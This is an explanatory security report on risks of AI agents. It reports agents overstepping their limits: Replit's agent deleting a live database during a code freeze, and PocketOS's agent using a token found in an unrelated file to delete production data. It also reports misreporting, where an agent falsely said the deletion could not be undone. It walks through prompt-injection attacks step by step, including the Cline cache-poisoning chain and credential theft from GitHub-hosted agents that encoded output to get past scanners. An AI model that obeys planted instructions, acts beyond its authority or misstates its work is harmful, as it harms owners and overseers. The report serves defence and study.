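Each property of the agent corresponds to a factor. Removing untrusted input would make n zero, removing production credentials would make L close to zero, and perfect review would make r equal to 1. Any one of these changes would reduce the expected loss to roughly zero, whatever the other factors are. Making the model harder to fool lowers p, but to reduce the expected loss to $10,000 that way, the shop would have to cut p from one success in 200 attempts to one in 20,000.

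The averages also don't show how often thefts happen or how large each one is. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the shop with the reviewer has about a 39% chance of at least one theft in the year, at $200,000 each. The shop with the narrow key will almost certainly suffer a theft and can expect about five, at $2,000 each. A small business might survive several $2,000 losses much more easily than a single $200,000 loss.

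### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but attackers repeat what works. If an attacker finds a successful wording on the 200th ticket, and it then works half the time, the remaining 800 tickets produce about 400 thefts. Even with the narrow key, the shop loses about $800,000 instead of $10,000. The shop therefore needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each refund.

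This is why Willison criticizes products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. He argues that even 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Attackers do seem to be making the effort. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by McKerchar of the security company Sophos, cites a Google study of a large public archive of web pages, which found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. It also says that the best-known examples are still mostly research demonstrations. An ordinary shop may therefore see far fewer than 1,000 hostile tickets a year for now, but it can't count on that number staying low.

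The reviewer's 90% is just as unreliable. The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally good at stopping every bad action, but the attacker writes the ticket that the reviewer will consult. A moving story about a parcel that arrived smashed may persuade both the model and the reviewer. People also tire of approving things. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so 93% isn't the share of attacks the users missed, but people who approve that often may well be doing it out of habit.

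The formula also treats losses as separate even though they come out of the same account. Five thefts of $200,000 are possible only if enough money passes through the account during the year. The formula also leaves out mistakes. For an agent that reads only the staff's list, n is zero and so is the expected loss, but that agent could still wipe the live database by mistake.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

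Willison liked the rule but soon objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. He said this pair can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data, but that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can freely write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, for example in a tight sandbox cut off from production. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

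The reply answers the objection in the shop example, because the payments account is a sensitive system by Ayzenberg's definition. But that definition makes the rule depend mostly on B. Developers have to decide in advance which systems are sensitive, and an agent with access to a system they wrongly dismissed will pass the test. The definition is also based on what matters to the agent's user, so an agent that reads web pages and can message anybody could harass strangers without touching anything its user cares about. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule doesn't cover, so "lower risk" is a fair label, unlike the earlier "safe".

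The properties can also be hard to tell apart. Published notes on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, give the example of the email assistant, whose inbox contains both spam and private letters. Removing untrusted input (A) while keeping private data (B) requires a way to separate the two. According to the same notes, a coding agent probably can't filter its material by author, because most code changes are unsigned. The shop's customer records pose the same problem because they are both private data and untrusted input.

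A system can also break the rule when each of its agents follows it. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. The only agent that read suppliers' email couldn't pay anyone or change a record, and each of the five satisfied the rule on its own. But the agents passed text to each other. Alhindi planted a note in an email with a genuine invoice, telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The coordinating agent did so in 7 of 40 runs. No money reached the attacker during the test, because the firm had already approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. Alhindi used one email and one small, older model, so the rate is weak evidence about other systems. But the route from the inbox to the list of bank accounts exists whichever model the firm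 uses, and checking each agent separately doesn't reveal it.

The most common complaint is that the rule forbids the products people want. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta limits what agents can be used for. McKerchar calls the danger "the architectural cost of usefulness", because practitioners want an agent to read their data, understand outside context and take action. He has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be worth having. To show how hard the rule is to follow, Oso, a software vendor, gives the example of a customer-support agent that takes questions from anyone on the internet and looks up their accounts.

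The complaint is right that the rule blocks legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues, who adopt the rule as an absolute limit, admit that it prevents tasks such as moving private code into a public repository. Starting a new session doesn't help if the new session needs the same combination. They propose that the owner approve an exception each time, or that a trusted process clean the material before a separate session receives it. But the forbidden agents are no safer because their work is useful. For example, a shop that ignores the rule because refunds are useful still has an agent that strangers can steer.

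Some products can avoid the conflict by doing things in a fixed order. In a blog post, Duffield proposes an agent with two phases. The agent can search the web freely at first, but it loses that ability before it queries production data. A person must review the prompt and approve the change before the agent can go back to the web. Meta allows a similar one-way switch, provided the agent can no longer communicate once it reaches internal systems. This can work for an agent that only looks something up in production and reports back to its user. For the shop, it fails in the second phase, because paying a refund changes state and the tickets are still in the prompt when the agent pays.

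## How does an attack get from a public message to a production credential?

Many software projects run agents like the imaginary shop's. These projects do much of their work in public, so outsiders can read an agent's configuration and reconstruct an attack afterwards. Two cases from early 2026 are unusually well documented. In one, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding tool, after a flaw in its support agent exposed the project's publishing credentials. In the other, researchers got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal their own keys.

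### Agents in a CI pipeline

A continuous integration (CI) pipeline automatically builds, tests or publishes software when something happens in a code repository. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in CI system, a maintainer writes a workflow file that names an event, such as a new issue, and the jobs to run when it occurs. GitHub runs the jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, a runner may hold a GitHub token, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys to other companies' services, depending on its configuration. These jobs used to run only fixed scripts, but maintainers now also use them to run agents that sort issues or review code. The workflow often pastes a stranger's title or message straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent may be running on a machine that holds these secrets.

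This arrangement is common. As of September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running its agent in workflows. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI components and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, about one for every 27 workflows. At least 343 of the flaws were not publicly known before. The researchers reported 187 of those first and heard back from 26 maintainers.

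Wang and colleagues describe two ways a stranger's text can lead to an action. The text can steer the agent's use of its tools, or it can influence the agent's written answer, which an ordinary script then acts on. In one workflow from OpenAI's public repository for Codex, the agent proposed labels for an issue and a script in a later job applied them. Removing the agent's tools would not have prevented an attack of the second kind, because the script relied on the agent's written answer.

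An agent can also treat a stranger's text as instructions from its operator. Coding agents look for instruction files in a repository and load them as guidance from its owners. Isbarov and colleagues put such a file in a pull request. In the workflows they tested, the runner fetched the proposed change before anyone had accepted it, and the agent loaded the file as trusted instructions. Across eleven attack scenarios, agents from all four providers tested were vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack, though the researchers had changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that outsiders' pull requests could reach its secrets.

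### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editor or run from the command line. The company behind it has celebrated five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and answered new issues. Adnan Khan, a security researcher who blogs as adnanthekhan, noticed a flaw in it later that month. In *Clinejection* he explains how one issue could lead to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. The attack crosses six trust boundaries:

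1. **Public issue to prompt.** Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, which inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.
2. **Prompt to runner.** The agent could run shell commands. A planted title could get it to install a software package from the attacker, and packages can contain scripts that run during installation. The attacker's code would then run without the model ever processing it.
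3. **Triage job to shared cache.** GitHub Actions stores files such as downloaded libraries so that later jobs can reuse them. Any workflow running on a repository's main branch can write to this cache. The triage job couldn't overwrite or delete existing entries, but since November 2025 GitHub has discarded the least recently used entries as soon as a cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until the genuine entries disappeared, then store his own under the same names.
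4. **Shared cache to release job.** At about two o'clock every night (UTC), another job built and published a preview version of Cline. It took its libraries from the cache, so it would run whatever the attacker had put there.
5. **Release job to publishing credentials.** That job held tokens for two marketplaces for editor extensions and for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.
6. **Preview release to production release.** The marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, and npm ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and the same package for its preview and production versions, so the preview tokens could publish either.

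According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the triage agent's GitHub token could only read the code and write to issues. An auditor would have found one other secret in that agent, an Anthropic API key, and might reasonably have concluded that a hijacked agent could only waste money and post offensive comments. The publishing tokens were in a separate job that used no language model and that no stranger could start.

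In the earlier formula, L (the loss a credential allows each time) for Cline's agent included the loss from a malicious update to a very large number of developers, although it seemed small from the agent's token alone. A threat model therefore also has to cover the places where an agent can write and a more privileged program later reads. The shop could have the same problem. Its agent writes to customer records, and if an accounting program with access to the bank reads those records every morning, the agent's blast radius (everything it could damage if hijacked) may include the bank account.

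Ordinary testing can easily miss routes like this one. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 attack channels on real GitHub runners, using disposable repositories, and 14 of them worked. They then ran the same channels in three simulated test environments for agents. The best simulator missed 10 of the 14 working attacks, and the other two missed all 14. The simulated shells lacked things that a real runner has, such as a GitHub token that a standard setup step writes into a configuration file. The simulators were not designed for CI pipelines, but a company that relies on one could get a clean result for an agent that leaks keys in production.

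### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan demonstrated only the start of the chain and did not run the attack against Cline itself. He copied Cline's repository, used his own API key, and got Claude to install the planted package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He worked out the later steps from Cline's workflow files and from his earlier research on caches, which had produced Cacheract, a public tool for testing such attacks.

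Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline several more times. After getting no substantive reply, he published on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. It had checked a management page that listed no active tokens and omitted the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline assured him the next day that it had replaced them all.

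On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a notice in the GitHub Advisory Database, describes one change to the package, which made it also install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent system that users hadn't asked for. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, puts downloads at about 4,000. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

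In the real attack, the token was certainly misused and the cache was probably poisoned. Prompt injection is the best available explanation for how the attack began, but nobody has published direct evidence of it. Khan found that several of Cline's nightly release jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February, leaving a trace characteristic of Cacheract, which suggests that somebody had poisoned the cache before he published. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says the entry point is unclear. Cline explains how the flaw could have exposed the token and says a third party used it, but doesn't identify any issue that contained the injection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the whole chain to an unknown actor, but with the word "reportedly".

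The leaked npm token was used eight days after the vulnerable agent was removed. It still worked because removing an agent does not revoke credentials that have already leaked. Cline had told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, which reduced its exposure. But that approval applied only to the company's own release process, so anyone with the token could publish without it.

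The GitHub notice rates the severity as low, which is fair for the package that users received. But users were lucky that the attacker didn't use the same token to deliver malware.

### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, April 2026) describes attacks on three companies' agents. Guan worked on two of the attacks with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The name is a pun on "command and control", the servers that hackers use to direct machines they have broken into. Guan needed no such server because the instructions and the stolen secrets both travelled through GitHub.

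- **Claude Code Security Review.** Anthropic's agent checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan put his instructions in the title of a pull request. The agent collected keys from the programs running on its machine and posted them in a public comment as a security finding.
- **Gemini CLI Action.** Google's agent responds to issues. Planted text in an issue's title and comments, including a fake section of "trusted" content, got it to post its Gemini API key in a public comment.
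- **GitHub Copilot Agent.** This agent writes code for issues that people assign to it. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the page but does pass to the agent. The agent saved credentials to a file and included the file in a pull request.

Copilot had the most protection. GitHub removed secrets from the shell's environment, scanned the agent's commits for text resembling credentials, and restricted its network connections with a firewall. Guan got past all three. The agent could read the secrets from other programs on the same machine, which still had them. Encoding the output hid the patterns the scanner was looking for. The firewall didn't block the output because it had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work.

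Willison usually advises cutting off the agent's outward channel, but that is difficult when the agent's job is to post reviews or propose code. An attacker can also easily remove the visible traces afterwards. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that an attacker could change the pull request's title back to something ordinary, close the pull request and delete the agent's message.

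The attacks don't work on every repository that uses these agents. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from outside copies of a repository, so the attack on Anthropic's reviewer works only if a project has chosen to make secrets available to those pull requests. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many.

### How the vendors handled the reports

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid a $100 bounty. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, but it reopened the report after Guan sent more evidence, and it paid him $500. According to Lyons, none of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Guan told her that some users had pinned their installation to a vulnerable version and might never learn that it was vulnerable.

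The repairs were narrow. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan says that Google added warnings to its agent's instructions but didn't change its tools, and that Anthropic blocked the one command he had used to list running programs. He points out that an agent could get the same information by reading certain system files.

Microsoft found a similar gap in the Claude Code Action, a related Anthropic product. Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell and removed secrets from its environment, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside that protection and could read the API key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, two weeks after Guan's post, and Anthropic fixed it by 5 May.

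Anthropic's documentation says that its security reviewer is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends that a maintainer approve every run on an outside contributor's pull request. A vendor could argue that a product working as documented has no flaw to list as a CVE. But the warning only helps people who read it, and an agent that reviews only trusted contributions is less useful to an open-source project, where the risky code mostly comes from strangers. Even if a CVE was the wrong form, the vendors could have published a notice with little effort.

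Cline's published notice describes a stolen npm token and an unauthorised release but does not mention the triage agent or prompt injection. Anyone classifying the incident from that notice for a count like OWASP's would probably file it under supply chain.

### The two cases compared

| | Cline | Comment and Control |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The title of an issue, which anyone with a GitHub account could open | The title of a pull request, the title and comments of an issue, or hidden text in an issue |
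| Production credentials | A restricted GitHub token and an Anthropic key in the agent's job; publishing tokens in the release job | API keys and GitHub tokens on the machine where the agent ran |
| Unattended execution | Yes | Yes for Anthropic's and Google's agents; a person had to assign the issue to Copilot |
| How the secrets got out | Probably through the shared cache and the release job | Through comments, logs and commits on GitHub |
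| Result | An unauthorised release with about 4,000 downloads | A demonstration by researchers |

Attackers could supply the input equally easily in both cases, and most of the difference lies in the credentials. Guan's attacks took secrets from the agent's own machine, so keeping those secrets elsewhere would have stopped them. Cline already kept its publishing tokens elsewhere, but it also needed to separate the jobs themselves, which involves how credentials are arranged as much as it involves agents.

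Copilot is the only agent in the table that needed a person's involvement, and that involvement gave little protection. The person who assigned the issue saw a harmless request on the page, while the agent received the same request with hidden instructions. Isbarov and colleagues argue that withholding advance approval for a run blocks the service as well as the attack, while granting it restores the exposure. A maintainer who approves the start of a run hasn't reviewed the actions that follow, so those actions are still unattended.

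### How often does this happen outside research?

The best evidence comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026). They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. Language models narrowed the results, and people reviewed all 5,251 remaining candidates. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo both work for Radware, which sells security products and benefits when threats look serious, so this low rate, their main result, runs against the company's interest.

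Most hidden text addressed to AI systems was harmless, and two thirds of it came from projects coordinating their own agents. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets and another 8 tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that someone had already approved the issue. The rest mostly tried to get an agent to do work for the attacker. Eleven of those were bait issues that one account had posted in its own repositories, asking any agent that took on the work to promote the account's projects.

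The average rate is a poor guide to a project's risk because attackers choose their targets. Repositories belonging to six large technology companies or their subsidiaries received 19 of the attacks, and Google's Gemini CLI repository alone received four between March and August 2026. Nine attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had presumably read the project's workflow first. In the formula, n (the number of hostile inputs an agent reads) is close to zero for most small projects and clearly above zero for well-known ones.

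The count is also too low, by an unknown amount. Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text, so they would have missed the attack Khan described and Guan's attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents. These all use visible issue titles, and Guan added visible comments in attacking Google's agent. The search also covered only a small sample of comments. But some of the 43 may be the work of security researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and Nakibly and Babo counted these because criminals could use the same services.

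An attempted attack may not succeed. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five current models, using fake tools so that nothing could leak. Four models carried out none of them, but a small, fast OpenAI model carried out 8, at least in part. This is worrying for triage, where a project may run an agent on every new issue and so has good reason to choose a cheap model. The test allowed each model only one response per attack, and the real agents' instructions may differ, so it doesn't show how many of the original attempts succeeded.

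Other evidence also suggests experimentation more than organised crime. Google's web study, which recorded the 32% rise in malicious attempts, found few injections aimed at stealing data. Most of the malicious ones looked like amateur experiments or pranks. Google sells AI agents, though, so it has its own reasons to sound reassuring. Microsoft has seen attempts in public repositories to attack several vendors' AI workflows. In one, an agent prepared a change that would have stolen website visitors' login sessions if anyone had merged it. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using a copy of a well-known project to test which injections work.

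When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so any agent that later searches the project's old issues can still read it.

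## Can the same damage happen without an attacker?

An agent that misreads an honest ticket can send the same refund request or database command as one manipulated by the hostile tickets in the shop's threat model. The payments company and the database will carry it out either way, because they check only the credential. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever their cause, and several accidents in 2025 and 2026 show why a threat model should too.

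### Replit's agent deletes a live database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses, spent nine days building an app with it. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the system, and returned to find that the agent had erased the database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

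The agent's credential was the app's own database connection. Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live data, so an agent working on a draft of the app could delete the real records. Lemkin had assumed the testing and live data were separate, and he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. But those warnings were only text in the prompt, and according to SaaStr, Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze.

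The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

SaaStr calls the false claim deception but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A language model can easily make a confident false statement about a feature it has no information on, so the agent may not have intended to deceive anyone. Either way, a user who believed the claim might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

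Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the company was at fault. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback feature, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the deletion entirely but doubts that the planning mode amounts to a real freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published app connects to a different one. Some published apps still used an older shared database, which a Replit migration guide scheduled for shutdown on 8 June 2026.

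Sotiropoulos uses the case as his example of a rogue agent (ASI10), though he mistakenly describes the database as Replit's own. The term "rogue" emphasises the agent's behaviour, but the most important fix changed only which database the agent could reach.

### An agent finds a key in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

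Nobody had given the agent a key for this. It searched the files it could read and found a Railway token in one unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody reviewed the command first.

Crane's customers had no record of the people arriving on Saturday to collect cars. The latest backup he could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the company later recovered the database. Tom's Hardware reports that the restoration was apparently complete.

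Several people could have prevented the loss, and they disagree about who should have. Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules, and Railway for deleting a live volume without confirmation. He also says every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens. He admits, though, that it wasn't obvious which kind to pick when creating one, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, points to PocketOS's own choice to keep such a powerful token in its code.

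Crane's claim about the tokens is too strong, but he has a point. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, such as one project or one environment. Abdelwahab mentions specific permissions only for a separate login system meant for outside apps. PocketOS could probably have used a token that didn't work in production, but it's less clear that it could have created one that only managed domains.

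Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain an action produces a plausible account from the text in its prompt, and that account needn't match what led to the action. Replit's agent similarly wrote that it had "panicked", and it made false claims about recovery in the same exchange. The PocketOS explanation is still useful because it quotes a rule from the agent's instructions, which forbade destructive commands in *git*, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway isn't a git command, so an agent could have done it without breaking that rule.

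### Passwords exposed during ordinary work

Agents can also leak secrets by accident. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the PC, including live passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant had repeatedly read whole configuration files across ten sessions. The article is tagged with the name of a security vendor, NordLayer, so the case may come from a company with a product to sell.

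Whoever set up that PC could have prevented the exposure by keeping production passwords off a machine used for code review. Once an agent reads a password, the password is in its prompt, which usually goes to the model's provider and often into logs. A backup can't undo that, so the owner can only replace the passwords and hope that nobody has already used them.

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described something similar in an unconfirmed August 2026 post on the company's developer forum, titled *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*. The user had asked the agent to make a small repair to a live Telegram service, including some garbled text and three button labels, and to keep production paused until someone reviewed a test message. But the approval setting was "Always Accept", so the user had given up the chance to stop each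 action.

An agent's request for approval can itself lead to leaked credentials. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the software saves that command, including any password in it, to a file. Developers sometimes publish the file with the rest of their project. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

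### Defences when every input is honest

In the three main cases, the trouble started with an empty query result, a credential that didn't match and a missing file. None of these contained a planted instruction, so neither a perfect filter for prompt injection nor a model trained to ignore planted instructions would have helped, although a generally more reliable model might have.

Limits on credentials and actions protect against both attacks and agent errors. A separate development database would have protected Lemkin's records from a hijacked agent as well as a mistaken one, and a token that couldn't reach PocketOS's production volume would have protected that volume in both cases. In a hypothetical example from Sotiropoulos, one agent reports a cyberattack that isn't happening, and others respond by shutting down parts of the network. The outage would be the same whether an attacker or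 the model's own error caused the false alert.

The earlier formula for expected loss can include mistakes:

expected loss = (n × p + m × q) × (1 − r) × L

Here m is the number of honest inputs in a year and q is the chance that one of them leads to a harmful action by mistake. As before, n is the number of hostile inputs, p is the chance that each one succeeds, r is the share of bad actions that review stops, and L is the loss each time. Suppose the shop receives 14,000 honest tickets a year and one in 7,000 causes a serious mistake, which makes two a year. The other invented numbers stay the same, so five attacks succeed and nobody reviews anything.

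| Arrangement | Loss from attacks | Loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, broad key ($200,000 each time) | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Perfect filter, broad key | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| No filter, narrow key ($2,000 each time) | $10,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |

The figures for mistakes are upper limits, because a mistaken refund will usually cost less than the key allows.

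Some limits protect better against accidents than against attacks. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began keeping volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours before erasing them. The delay works well if the owner notices that the database is missing, but it doesn't stop an attacker from copying the data and leaving the original in place.

Limits also can't prevent mistakes within the agent's authority, such as a small refund to the wrong customer. The data security company Cyberhaven tested five AI models on simulated business tasks in which agents had permission to publish information externally. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). A company could prevent this by removing the permission to publish, but if publishing is the agent's job, a person or another system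 has to check the content.

### People make these mistakes too

Human operators also delete things they shouldn't, so Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The API erased the volume immediately, whether the request came from an agent or an ordinary script. On this view, PocketOS suffered a familiar kind of accident through an API that didn't yet have the dashboard's undo period.

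Abdelwahab nevertheless thinks agents are different. He argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, but agents tend to keep going and can make things worse. This fits the PocketOS incident, where the agent met an obstacle and went looking for a key. But Abdelwahab gives no figures, and his company has some interest in directing attention to agents after its own API deleted a customer's database.

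News stories can't settle how agents compare with people, because an agent that wipes a database is still new enough to make headlines, while an engineer who does the same may only have to explain it to a manager. A fair comparison would count the mistakes people and agents make on the same tasks with the same credentials, and how many tasks each group completes. It would also record how much damage each mistake did and whether anyone could reverse it. Cyberhaven's 87% would mean more beside a figure for employees given the same 100 tasks. Apiiro's 2,539 credentials would mean more beside the number of projects that use Claude Code and the rate at which developers publish passwords without its help.

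Because serious mistakes are rare, the tests would have to be large. If an agent completes N independent tasks without a disaster, testers can be about 95% confident that its true disaster rate is below 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tasks without a disaster.

An agent that makes fewer mistakes per change than a person can still cause more accidents, because it makes more changes. Suppose an engineer makes one disastrous mistake in every 10,000 changes to a live system and makes 500 changes a year. That is one disaster about every 20 years. An agent with half that error rate that makes 50,000 changes a year would cause a disaster two or three times a year. A company deciding whether to hand over the work therefore needs to know how many disasters to expect each year, as well as the error rate per change.

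## Can the model be made to ignore planted instructions?

Developers try to stop prompt injection at the model by training it to give some sources of instructions more weight than others, and by adding classifiers, usually smaller models that flag suspicious text or actions. Both defenses make planted instructions less likely to work, and the newest models resist them much better than earlier ones did. But attacks still succeed often enough to matter for an agent like the shop's.

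### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI calls the ranking of roles in a prompt an instruction hierarchy, in which text that a tool returns has no authority of its own. To teach a model this hierarchy, developers need examples in which the sources conflict. An example might contain the shop's instructions, a ticket about a broken kettle, and a planted line telling the agent to refund a different payment. The training rewards the model for handling the kettle complaint as if the planted line weren't there, and penalises it for issuing the other refund.

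A model trained on only a few kinds of attack may learn to resist only those, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, an automated agent that looks for injections that work (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The training is also meant to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks.

The ticket agent is a hard case for this training because it has to consider requests from strangers, such as "Please refund my kettle", and act on some of them. A ticket can also mislead without giving orders, for example by falsely stating that the shop has waived its usual 30-day limit. A model that refused every command in a ticket might still act on that claim. So the model has to learn how much a ticket may influence each decision, which is harder to specify than "ignore instructions in tickets".

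### Classifiers that screen text and actions

A classifier can check each ticket before it enters the prompt, or check the model's output before the software acts on it. The classifier typically produces a score, and the developers set the threshold at which it blocks the ticket or output. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate tickets.

Gao and colleagues built AttnLocate, a detector that uses the model's attention weights, which govern how much each earlier piece of text contributes to what the model writes next. It uses these weights to find the passage that led to a tool call, then checks whether whoever supplied the passage has enough authority for that action. On two existing collections of attacks, it caught 93.4% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones.

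If those rates applied to the shop's tickets, using the earlier invented figures of 1,000 hostile and 14,000 honest tickets a year, the detector would miss 66 hostile tickets, though the model might resist many of them. It would also flag 938 honest tickets, or two or three a night, which someone would have to review in the morning.

The detector also needs access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have that access, though the model's provider could run the detector. The shop would also have to set a policy on what tickets may influence. The policy could easily forbid a ticket from causing changes to another customer's record, but it couldn't forbid tickets from causing refunds, so a fraudulent refund request would come from an approved source.

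### How AgentDojo measures resistance

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents in simulated settings that include an office, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. The researchers paired these with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, to make 629 security tests.

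In each test, the agent works on the ordinary task, and one of its tools returns text containing the planted instruction. Afterwards, software inspects the simulated bank or mailbox to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got the money. This gives three measurements:

- **Usefulness without an attack:** the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- **Usefulness under attack:** the share it completes correctly despite a planted instruction.
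- **Attack success rate:** the share of tests in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

The usefulness figures matter because an agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero. The shop would have no use for a defence that stopped attacks by blocking every refund.

AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks and lets researchers write their own. A developer who tests only against the fixed set learns little about how well an agent would resist an attacker who rewords the attack after each failure.

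### What happens when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence. For most of these defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero.

Their automated attacks all worked in roughly the same way. A program proposed wordings, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the best wordings to write the next batch. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

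| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Every case tested |
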